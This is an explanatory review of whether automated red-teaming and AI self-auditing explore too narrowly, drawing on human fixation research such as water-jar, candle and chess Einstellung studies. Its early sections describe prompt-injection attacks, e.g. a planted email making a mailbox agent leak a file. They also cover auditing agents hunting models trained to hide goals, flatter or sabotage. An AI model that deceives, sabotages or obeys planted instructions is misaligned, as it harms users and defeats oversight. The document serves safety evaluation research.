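# Fixation in AI search: do automated red-teaming and self-auditing explore too narrowly?

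## What are fixation, automated red-teaming and self-auditing?

Fixation occurs when a salient idea, example or habit tends to keep a searcher from finding an available alternative. For example, someone who usually leaves their house keys in a coat pocket might search that pocket twice and then check their other coats, while the keys are still in the outside of the front door. The coat pocket was a sensible first guess, but they kept searching coats after it had failed. Psychologists have produced fixation in laboratories since the 1940s, using simple puzzles.

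Before releasing an AI model, developers search for ways it can fail. For example, a user might talk it into helping with a crime, an instruction hidden in an email might make it leak a file, or it might deceive people unprompted. Deliberately searching for such failures is called red-teaming. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, does the searching. In self-auditing, the search is done by the model itself, a copy of it, or a closely related model.

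Some of the people who build such searches are among those who suspect they can fixate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an AI investigator that could sometimes uncover another model's hidden goal but "struggles with fixating on early hypotheses".

### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training consists of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies.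 The context is everything the model is given when it makes its next prediction: the prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results.

Sampling temperature controls how the program picks a continuation. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt produces much the same answer every time. Higher temperatures let it pick less likely continuations but don't change the model's weights, so ten samples at a high temperature can differ in phrasing and still share one idea.

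A model is first pretrained on a vast body of text, which gives it a general command of language and facts. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance into that of an assistant that declines dangerous requests. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The same method can train a model to be an attacker by rewarding successful attacks.

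Researchers also need to tell whether two attacks are alike, and they use embeddings to do this. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, or a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings near each other. The distance between two attacks is only a rough measure of their similarity, since attacks about the same subject may be close together even when they use different tricks.

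### One cycle of red-teaming

Suppose the target, meaning the model under test, is an assistant that reads a customer's mailbox. Someone sets the goal of making it send a private file to an outsider. The attacker, the model that generates the test inputs, writes a message to plant in the mailbox. After the target comes across the message in its work, a judge, which may be another model or an ordinary program, checks whether the file was sent. If so, the attempt counts as a success; otherwise, the attacker tries something else. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces the company's automated red-teamer, describes the same loop of sending a prompt, observing the response and iterating.

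*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) divides the step from a failed attempt to the next one into two jobs. A critic works out from the record of the attempt why it failed, and a proposer uses that diagnosis to create a new attack. Fixation could occur in either job, if the critic keeps giving the same explanation or the proposer answers every explanation with the same kind of attack.

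This kind of revision happens within the context and doesn't change the attacker's weights. The alternative is to train the attacker on its results. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a small version of the full cycle. The attacker, sampling at temperature one, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, 1,536 in all. The target answered them at temperature zero. A classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure, and reinforcement learning made attacks more probable if they scored above the average for their behaviour. After two such updates, the target was trained on successful attacks to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer. A target trained this way is called a defender. Each run had twelve of these cycles.

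The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker that succeeds on one of eight attempts at every goal scores 12.5% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Neither measures how similar the successful attacks are to each other.

### Auditing agents and self-audits

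A red-teamer in the mailbox example starts with a named failure. An auditing agent is a model that uses tools to investigate a target for unwanted behaviour over many steps. It often has to guess which failure to look for as well as how to bring it out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a testbed that shows the difference clearly. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess to it when asked. The auditing agent keeps a log of observations and a running list of suspected behaviours, and ends with at most ten guesses. One of the hidden behaviours is to give only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An agent that never poses as such a researcher sees only normal behaviour, and, as Sheshadri and colleagues put it, "cannot identify something it never observes".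 The agent's early guesses determine which questions it asks next, so after a wrong guess it may never make the observation that would correct it.

Developers can supply some of the ideas about what to test. Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri that works from seed instructions, which are short written descriptions of scenarios to explore. For each one, the auditing agent makes a plan, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and flattery. Petri's first demonstration used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic acknowledged that so few scenarios left many possible edge cases unexplored, and that using current AI systems as auditors was also a limitation.

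An audit can be more or less of a self-audit, depending on how closely the auditing agent is related to the target. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports about 4,100 investigation sessions per model, from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic used close relatives of Mythos 5.1 to examine it. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, and a variant of Mythos 5 served as investigators, and Mythos 5 also served as judge. Anthropic went further with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that model's system card. The model itself served as one of two investigators and judges, whereas Anthropic had previously relied on an older model so that no model would grade itself.

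The auditor and target are closer still when the session that has just resisted an attack also explains why the attack failed. Kang and colleagues call this self-criticism and compare it with criticism from a separate session of the same model. Both critics have the same weights, but only the first has the whole context of the attempt. The second works from whatever record the experimenters pass on. An auditor closely related to its target could find weak points quickly, because it may respond to the same cues, but it could also miss the same ideas.

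### Three kinds of narrowness

"Too narrow" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest form of fixation, the attacker keeps sending essentially the same message with a few words changed. Embeddings detect this well. Tava counts two attacks on the same behaviour as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

Repeated strategies are harder to see than repeated wording. A hundred attacks may have almost no sentences in common and still all rely on the same strategy, such as a false claim of authority. To track this, Tava sorts successful attacks into seven families of strategy by how closely they match short descriptions, with an eighth group for the rest. A higher temperature may well reduce repeated wording without changing the mix of strategies. Researchers use the term "diversity collapse" when a search settles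 on a few kinds of output, in wording or in strategy.

A search can also try many kinds of attack without anyone questioning how the task is framed. In red-teaming, the framing includes the list of harms, the language of the prompts and the judge's definition of failure. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that an optimiser working through a fixed set of harms "has no way to notice that the set is missing entries". Gaikwad cites cryptography as a precedent. For about two decades, academics judged systems by their mathematics, until a 1993 survey of fraud against cash machines traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the exploitation of human procedures.

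Gaikwad also ran a small test, putting requests from a standard list of harmful behaviours to one open-weight model in six languages. None of the 75 English prompts drew an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog did. Machines produced both the translations and the safety labels, and the samples are small, so the percentages for individual languages are not very reliable. Still, a search confined to English would have found no unsafe responses. Anthropic's *System Card* acknowledges a similar gap, since most of its audit sessions were in English. It also lists other gaps, including very long tasks and scenarios with several AI agents, though it can list only those that someone has already noticed.

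### What a narrow search costs

Automated red-teaming is meant to find weaknesses so that developers can fix them. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the same class succeeds less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The search needs to be broad because developers can't train a model against a weakness it never reached. Tava adds that similar attacks give defenders a narrower range of failures to learn from. The technical paper on OpenAI's system, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), lists diversity among its aims for an attacker, which should not settle into a single style even when its goal stays the same.

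Fixation also makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which is good evidence that it resists GPT-Red. The wider the range of attacks GPT-Red tries, the stronger the evidence that the model resists attackers in general.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a clean result is worth. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 or only to 1 in 200. Each harmless answer is slightly more probable if the lower rate is the true one. After *n* independent prompts with no harmful answer, one should multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

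[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, this comes to about 0.07, so finding no failures is strong evidence. For rarer failures, with candidate rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is 0.77, so the same result barely changes the odds.

The formula assumes independent prompts, so it gives too low a factor when prompts repeat the same ideas. If 520 prompts are variations on a few ideas and amount to only 20 independent tries, the factor in the easier case rises from 0.07 to about 0.90, although the report would still show 520 attempts and no failures.

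Researchers can also test a search directly by planting a failure and checking whether the search finds it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. A clean audit from that pair is therefore some evidence against open sabotage, but much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage.

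### The case for a focused search

Breadth is not good in itself. Each attempt used on an unlikely idea leaves one fewer for a likely idea, and many varied but weak attacks may find nothing. Practitioners with a background in reinforcement learning, interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), described red-teaming as an exploration problem. In reinforcement learning, the difficulty with exploration is knowing when to try something new and when to keep using what has already worked.

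Kaur's analysis gives a good argument for focused search. A test's value depends on how sharply it separates a risky model from an acceptable one. If a campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failure to break the model cuts the odds that it is risky by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. The percentages are illustrative, but for any failure that developers already have reason to expect, a few well-aimed attempts can be more informative than thousands of varied ones.

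Auditors choose where to look for much the same reason. Anthropic's *System Card* defends artificial scenarios because they let the company target the situations it considers most informative or dangerous. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that red-teaming mandates range from finding any harmful behaviour to assessing specific risks. A search that would be negligent under a broad mandate may be right for a targeted one. Even Gaikwad, who worries mainly about what the lists omit, accepts that automated attackers search within them better than people do.

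An attacker that repeats itself has not necessarily fixated. If one strategy keeps exposing serious failures, it is reasonable to keep using it, at least until a developer fixes them. Repetition is fixation only if a familiar idea kept the searcher from trying an available alternative that would have found failures the search missed.

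## How do people become fixated?

To show that someone has fixated, an experimenter must know that the person could have found a better solution. Experimenters usually give two groups the same problem, but first give only one group an experience that makes a particular idea salient. If that group misses a solution that the other group finds, the problem can't simply have been too hard.

### The water jars

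The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1942. Participants had three unmarked jars and had to measure out a target amount of water. For example, jar A might hold 21 units, jar B 127 and jar C 3, with a target of 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100. Luchins gave people a series of problems that all had the solution B − A − 2C.

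The next problem, a "critical" one, had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but it is much easier to fill A and pour off enough to fill C, since 23 − 3 = 20. The old formula fails on a later "extinction" problem. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, for example, B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives the right answer.

Most people kept using the long method. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems were long ones. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method and that 64% then failed the extinction problem. Only 5% of a control group that started with the critical problems failed it. Luchins called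 this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting. Psychologists also use the term "mental set".

The critical problems are weaker evidence of fixation than they seem. Shulman objected that someone who has practised the long formula can apply it in a few seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably take longer than the shortcut saves. In a later experiment, people who had been told that one formula would solve every problem said they kept using it because it was quick and convenient. That sounds more like a reasonable choice than a failure to see the shortcut. The extinction problem avoids this objection because the old formula doesn't solve it.

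But failure on the extinction problem depends heavily on the amount of practice. Luchins had stated, without systematic data, that practice problems beyond the first made no difference. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems. Each student then attempted two critical problems, an extinction problem, and two more critical problems.

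| Practice problems solved first | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both critical problems before extinction | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both critical problems after extinction | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins was right that the habit forms quickly, since a single practice problem cut the use of the short method from 76% to 22%. He seems to have been wrong about the rest, because students with more practice performed worse overall, and those with the most practice often went back to the long formula even after it had failed on a problem (last row). The groups averaged fewer than 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

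Every student in the table with five practice problems solved the extinction problem, whereas most of Luchins's participants failed it after similar practice. It isn't clear why, but one possible reason is pressure, which had a large effect in Luchins's own work. Under ordinary conditions, 58% of the schoolchildren he tested failed the extinction problem, compared with 95 of 98 children who were told that the test was timed and would affect their grades.

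In *The Effects of Perceptual Cues and Extrinsic Motivation on Creative Problem Solving*, Malter varied the conditions more systematically. In this version, 104 students imagined measuring out flu vaccine at a campus clinic. When students had only a minute per problem, the Einstellung effect on the test problems was 54%. It was 32% when they had more time but were told that the vaccine would run out unless they used the most economical solutions. With scale drawings of the containers, the figures were 62% and 17%. So people find the short method more often when they have a reason to look for it, which supports Shulman's objection, although this did not remove the effect entirely.

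### Familiar objects and flawed examples

People can also bring a habit with them to an experiment. In the candle problem, which Karl Duncker published in 1935, participants get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the candle to a wall so that wax doesn't drip on the table below. Many people try to tack the candle to the wall or glue it with melted wax. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it.

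Duncker thought people saw the box as a container for tacks and so didn't consider using it as a shelf. This is functional fixedness, in which an object's usual function keeps someone from thinking of another use for it. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 and gave everyone the same materials. People were about twice as likely to solve the problem if the box was empty when they received it as they were if it held the tacks.

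Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz produced functional fixedness in 1951 by varying what people did before trying to solve a problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging, and the only weights available were an electrical switch and a relay. People who had just wired a circuit with the relay all chose the switch as their weight, and most of those who had wired a circuit with the switch chose the relay. People who had wired neither circuit used the two equally. Participants solved the problem but did not realize that the earlier task had affected their choice of weight. When asked, they said that the object they had picked was obviously better for the job.

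Offering people money doesn't necessarily help them overcome fixation. Sam Glucksberg offered some participants in the candle problem cash prizes for solving it quickly. They did worse than people offered no prize when the boxes were full, but the prizes did no clear harm when the boxes were empty. Glucksberg thought that stronger motivation makes people persist longer with their dominant habit, so it hurts most when that habit is wrong.

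In design work, the salient idea is often an example. David Jansson and Steven Smith (1991) asked designers to create things such as a cheap, disposable, spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an existing design with flaws. Those who saw the example tended to copy its features, including the flaws. Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg later gave the cup task, and similar ones for a bicycle rack and a cream cheese container, to students with no design training. The students also became fixated on the examples, even though the materials pointed out the flaws.

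The flaws matter here because copying an example can be sensible. An example shows what works, and reusing a good part of it saves effort, but that is no reason to copy a part that defeats the purpose of the cup. Even so, some participants may have copied because they thought the example was what the experimenter wanted, and a count of copied features can't distinguish this from a failure to think of anything else.

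### Chess players who looked for a better move

Water jars and tack boxes are puzzles for beginners, but researchers can use chess to test for fixation in people with thousands of hours of experience. Official ratings measure each player's skill.

Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's method to chess in 1990. In one experiment, six players saw positions that had both a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. Six comparable players saw the same positions with one piece changed so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the better one 69% of the time.

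Bilalić and colleagues used a similar design with stronger players. The test position allowed a "smothered mate", a famous sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. It wins in five moves, but a less familiar sequence wins in three. The players had unlimited time, thought aloud and were asked for the shortest win. All six grandmasters found it, as did three of six international masters, two of eleven masters and none of eleven candidate masters. The players who missed it then saw the position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate, and all of them found the three-move win.

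To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players. Five of eight "Class A" players solved it, as did one of eight in Class B and none of eight in Class C. Masters given the position with the smothered mate therefore did about as well as Class B players given the position without it. Those Class B players were rated three standard deviations lower, and a player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. The groups were small, but *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports similar results for other chess problems.

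Every player had noticed the smothered mate first and then said they were looking for something shorter. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tracked the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters to find out what players do after noticing the smothered mate. One group saw the original position and the other the altered one. Some squares matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the shorter win, so the time spent looking at each set is a rough measure of which solution a player was considering.

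Everybody in the second group found the shorter win, but nobody in the first group did. The first group kept looking at the squares for the smothered mate while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and they spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win. The second group at first divided their attention evenly and concentrated on the right squares only shortly before announcing the solution.

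This is probably the most useful result in the literature on fixation, because it shows that a sincere report of having looked for alternatives isn't good evidence of a broad search. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eyes and found the same bias toward the familiar solution. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. Fixation in chess seems to be strongest when the first idea is good enough that nothing shows it needs replacing.

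### Why the first idea keeps its hold

People become fixated partly because some ideas come to mind much more easily than others. Chess players have seen the smothered mate many times and in many settings, so a new position readily brings it to mind, while they have fewer memories that point to the rarer solution. Theories of skill differ on the details. In one, stored examples race each other and the example with the most copies tends to win. In another, practice strengthens a rule until it fires automatically. All of them predict that the familiar solution will arrive first and with little effort. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021), in *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, similarly trace functional fixedness to strong associations, and note that weaker ones are easier to adjust when a problem requires it.

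A strong habit can also displace a better method that the searcher already knows. Shulman let ten rats learn a short, direct path to food, then used a harness to make each one take a long zigzag path about fifty times. Once the harness was off, the rats took the long path far more often than they had before, although the short one was open. Rats in a maze are very different from people designing a coffee cup, but ignorance of the short path can't explain the rats' behavior.

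Strong associations explain why an idea comes first, but not why people fail to move past it. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the first idea directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. The searcher then picks up more information that fits the idea and less that doesn't, so the idea looks better and better. They suggest that the same process lies behind confirmation bias and scientists' tendency to discount results that contradict a favoured theory. Chess players' eye movements support this account for one kind of chess problem, but its extension to other biases is a hypothesis that they leave to future work.

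Familiar patterns can slow people down without drawing longer looks. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) had 60 students try to solve 72 anagrams, each with a group of three letters in the middle and three single letters around it. The solution used all three middle letters and two of the others. When the middle letters spelled a word, students took longer to find the solution (15.3 seconds against 13.4), but they spent less time on each look at the middle letters and more on each look at the single ones. The word was apparently easier to hold in mind and harder to break up. Students solved 51.7% of the anagrams with a word in the middle and 53.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

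People may also stop searching too soon, because a poor solution that works gives no sign that a better one exists. But in the first chess experiment, players who missed the shorter win gave up on finding it after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, while those who found it needed 7 to 10 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the successful players didn't simply look for longer.

That is right as a comparison between the two groups, but early stopping could still have hurt the players who failed. Once the smothered mate was gone, the candidate masters among them took two minutes on average to find the other win. A separate group of similar experts, who had never seen the original position, solved the altered one in 37 seconds on average. Someone who gives up after 8 seconds would often miss a solution that takes 37 seconds to find, even without biased attention. The eye movements show that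 attention was biased too, but we can't tell from these experiments how many players would have found the other win if they had kept looking for another minute.

The same question arises in radiology, where readers who find one abnormality on an image become more likely to miss another, an effect called "satisfaction of search." Readers could stop searching once they are satisfied, as the name suggests, or keep searching while the first abnormality continues to draw their attention. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1995 eye-tracking study of chest X-rays by Samuel and colleagues to explain why experts miss the second abnormality. Because some abnormalities are hard to see anyway, researchers need to compare how often readers detect the same abnormality with and without another one on the image to demonstrate the effect.

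A chess player who misses the three-move win still wins the game, because the shorter win is a better answer to the same question. A second abnormality on an X-ray is a separate finding, and the patient may need treatment for both. Searching an AI model for failures is more like reading an X-ray, because finding one failure doesn't make the others any less important.

### Does expertise help or hurt?

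Expertise could increase fixation or reduce it. Practice makes responses automatic, and automatic responses are hard to suppress when a problem calls for something else. But experts also know more solutions and notice finer differences between situations, which should make them less likely to become fixated.

Jennifer Wiley's 1998 experiments are the classic evidence that knowledge can make problems harder to solve. People saw three words and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but someone who knows baseball may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home". On misleading items like this, people who knew more about baseball did worse. Wiley's explanation was that experts give too much weight to what they know and too little to the problem itself. Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg mention a similar finding that expertise in algebra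 can make it harder to solve arithmetic puzzles that need an unusual step. By contrast, five-year-olds show no sign of functional fixedness in tests where seven-year-olds do, apparently because they don't yet treat an object's intended purpose as special.

Bilalić and colleagues don't think such results show that experts are inflexible in their own field. The word puzzles were outside the baseball fans' expertise, and the test included items chosen so that baseball knowledge would mislead. They make the same objection to a study in which bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep rule changes, since a game with new rules is a different game. The experts still played it better than the novices did. Another well-known finding, that waitresses and bartenders are worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, is doubtful because a more carefully controlled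 replication found that people with such experience were better at it.

In chess, expertise helped. The share of players who found the shorter win rose with skill, from none of the candidate masters to all of the grandmasters. Like everyone else, the grandmasters noticed the smothered mate first, but they saw the shorter win a few seconds later. The researchers attribute this to the rarer solution also being well established in the grandmasters' memories. If so, experience protects people only where it has included the alternatives, and more practice on the same few patterns might just strengthen the habit, as 40 practice problems did with the water jars.

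Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to a number of players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter win. So a candidate master's knowledge kept them from finding a solution that they could otherwise have found, but a weaker player wouldn't have found it either.

Experts also underestimated how strong the effect was. The researchers showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked them what share of players would find the shorter one. They predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. One expert advised the researchers to find a harder problem, saying that no master would miss the answer to this one.

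## What breaks fixation in people?

The chess players who missed the shorter win believed they were looking for it, so telling people to search harder probably won't help much. Most remedies psychologists have tested instead change what people remember of earlier attempts, how they describe the problem, what examples they see, when they drop a line of thought, or who does the searching.

The studies also measure success differently. If a puzzle has one answer, researchers record how many people find it. If the task is open, such as thinking of uses for a brick, they may count the ideas, count the categories they fall into, or score their originality or quality. A remedy can raise one of these measures and lower another.

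### Breaks and forgetting

The best-studied remedy is to put the problem aside for a while, which psychologists call incubation. In the usual experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else and then returns to it, while a control group works for the same total time without a break.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled the results of such experiments and found that breaks help. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, gives the average benefit across their 117 studies as 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who took a break would do better than about 61% of those who worked straight through. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a somewhat larger benefit of 0.39 standard deviations across 52 studies of creative tasks.

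Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more on open-ended tasks than on word or visual puzzles, and more when people had already worked on the problem for longer. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit, and on word puzzles an easy activity was better than resting. But Liu and colleagues found that the mental load of the activity made no difference, so there is weaker evidence for choosing an easy activity than for taking a break.

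Sleep may be an especially good break. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, describe an experiment by Wagner and colleagues that resembles the water jars. People learned a slow method that worked, but a hidden rule would have given the answer much faster. Almost 60% of those who slept overnight before continuing discovered the rule, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake for the same length of time.

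Psychologists disagree about why breaks help. One possibility is that people keep working on the problem during the break. They should then do worse at the task they were assigned for that time, but Gilhooly's laboratory found no sign of this.

Another possibility is that people forget the ideas that were misleading them. Steven Smith gave people word problems with misleading cues, and let those who failed try again after breaks of different lengths. They were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten the cue, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. But when Segal gave people a geometry puzzle, a 12-minute break helped no more than a 4-minute one. Segal concluded that people may only need to take their attention off the problem.

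Gilhooly favours a third explanation, that people continue to work on the problem unconsciously as one idea activates others associated with it. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people hear the instructions and then take a break before starting. The break helps even though they have no failed approach to forget yet. In one study, where people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, it helped more than a break taken partway through.

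This is a good argument that forgetting can't explain every benefit of a break. But we learn little from it about how people escape fixation on a failed attempt, because the participants hadn't yet made an attempt when they took the break. Where experimenters have deliberately misled people, forgetting looks like the better explanation. Vul and Pashler reported in 2007 that breaks helped only people who had first been misdirected, which conflicts with Gilhooly's results.

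Recent studies of mind wandering during incubation have had mixed results. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) linked it to gains in a writing task. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* reports no observable effect on open-ended tasks and only a limited benefit on easier problems with a single answer.

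If forgetting helps, people might not need a break. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024) tested this in *Preventing fixation*, using three-word puzzles like the ones Wiley gave to baseball fans. Before each set of puzzles, 72 German speakers saw a list of 16 words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Six of the words were misleading. For example, one puzzle gave the German words for "hut", "food" and "tax", which all form compounds with the word for "dog". The list included "mountain", which goes with "hut" but not with the other two. One group was told to remember the misleading words and the other to forget them.

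The group that tried to forget solved 36.7% of the puzzles that the misleading words were meant to disrupt, while the other group solved 27.3%. On puzzles unrelated to the lists, the group that tried to forget solved 37.6% and the other group solved 43.5%, a difference that could be chance. The group that tried to forget did about equally well on both kinds of puzzle, so trying to forget seems to have removed the handicap. People who recalled more of the misleading words at the end tended to have a larger handicap.

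But the experiment made forgetting unusually easy. The researchers knew which words would mislead people and gave the instruction a few seconds after each word appeared. Someone stuck on a real problem usually came up with the misleading idea themselves, thinks it is promising, and doesn't know which idea to forget.

### Redescribing the problem

People can forget a bad idea and still have no better one. Describing the problem differently may help them find one.

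McCaffrey (2012), in *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*, argues that inventors and puzzle solvers succeed by noticing a feature that people usually overlook. Bownds (2012), in a post of the same title, explains one of McCaffrey's examples, in which someone has to fasten two heavy steel rings together using only a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings, so the solution is to scrape the wax away with the edge of the cube and tie them with the wick.

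McCaffrey's "generic-parts technique" is to divide each object into parts and check whether the description of each part implies a use. If it does, the solver describes the part again by its material and shape. For example, "wick" implies burning, so the solver calls it a string, and then perhaps a bundle of long fibres. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, people trained in the technique solved eight problems 67% more often than untrained people. This gain is relative, so if untrained people solved three problems in ten, trained people would solve five.

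The technique should work best when people are stuck on an object's usual function, as with Duncker's box of tacks. Its value is less clear for a chess player, who already knows everything a bishop can do.

People can also come to see a problem differently by physically handling its parts. In the "cheap necklace" problem, they have four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which takes four joins and costs 20 cents. The solution is to open all three links of one chain, for 6 cents, and use them to connect the other three chains, for 9.

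In *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* (Henok, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2018), students attempted this problem twice, two weeks apart. Some worked on paper and others had metal chains they could open and close. The results below are for students who failed the first time.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Solved it on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Paper | 5 of 33 (15%) |
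| Paper | Chains | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Chains | Chains | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Chains | Paper | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Having the chains for the second attempt helped a lot, but having had them two weeks earlier did not help students who returned to paper. The break may have done little. Every student had one, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of trying again. Over 40% of the students who started with chains solved the problem on the first attempt, so the chains probably account for much of the 61%.

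### Warnings and unusual examples

When an example causes fixation, the simplest remedy is to warn people not to copy it. In the coffee-cup experiments, pointing out a design's flaws didn't stop students from copying them. But Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, found that an explicit warning against copying reduced fixation. They tested some students who thought aloud and others who worked in silence, so having to talk doesn't seem to explain the result.

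The warning may have worked partly by correcting students who thought the experimenter wanted something like the example. The experiments measured only how much people copied the example. Less copying doesn't necessarily mean the designs were better or differed much from each other.

Another option is to show people a different example. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel. People who copied more from the examples also tended to have better ideas. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example worked best.

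Sio and colleagues suggest that an uncommon example leads people to search one unfamiliar area deeply instead of moving between many. This is useful for a designer who needs one excellent product, but it could harm someone who needs a complete list, such as an engineer trying to think of every way a bridge could fail.

Examples could also reduce variety without causing fixation. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* contrasts two explanations: designers may unconsciously conform to an example, or the example may use up some of the available solutions before they start. Someone who has already seen the three most obvious ideas and has to add new ones has fewer easy ideas left.

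*The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) proposed that some kinds of example restrict people's thinking while others stimulate it. Researchers in this line of work later asked people how to drop a hen's egg ten metres without breaking it. *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation* (Ezzat, Camarda and colleagues, 2017) reports that 81% of the solutions in a database built over five years fell into just three categories: cushioning the landing, slowing the fall and protecting the egg. People proposed more original solutions after seeing an example from outside these categories, but fewer and less original ones after seeing an example from inside them.

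### Telling people when to move on

Someone can also interrupt a search each time it returns to familiar ideas. This changes the stopping rule, which determines when a person drops one line of thought and tries another.

Ezzat and colleagues tested this with the egg problem. Sixty students each had ten minutes to send ideas by text chat to an experimenter, who sent a short reply to each one. In one group, the experimenter replied "search for another path" to ideas in the three obvious categories and "continue in this path" to all others. A second group got the opposite replies. For the third group, the experimenter only acknowledged each idea.

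| Feedback | Average number of obvious ideas | Average number of other ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Steered away from the obvious categories | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Neutral | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Steered towards the obvious categories | 7.9 | 2.8 |

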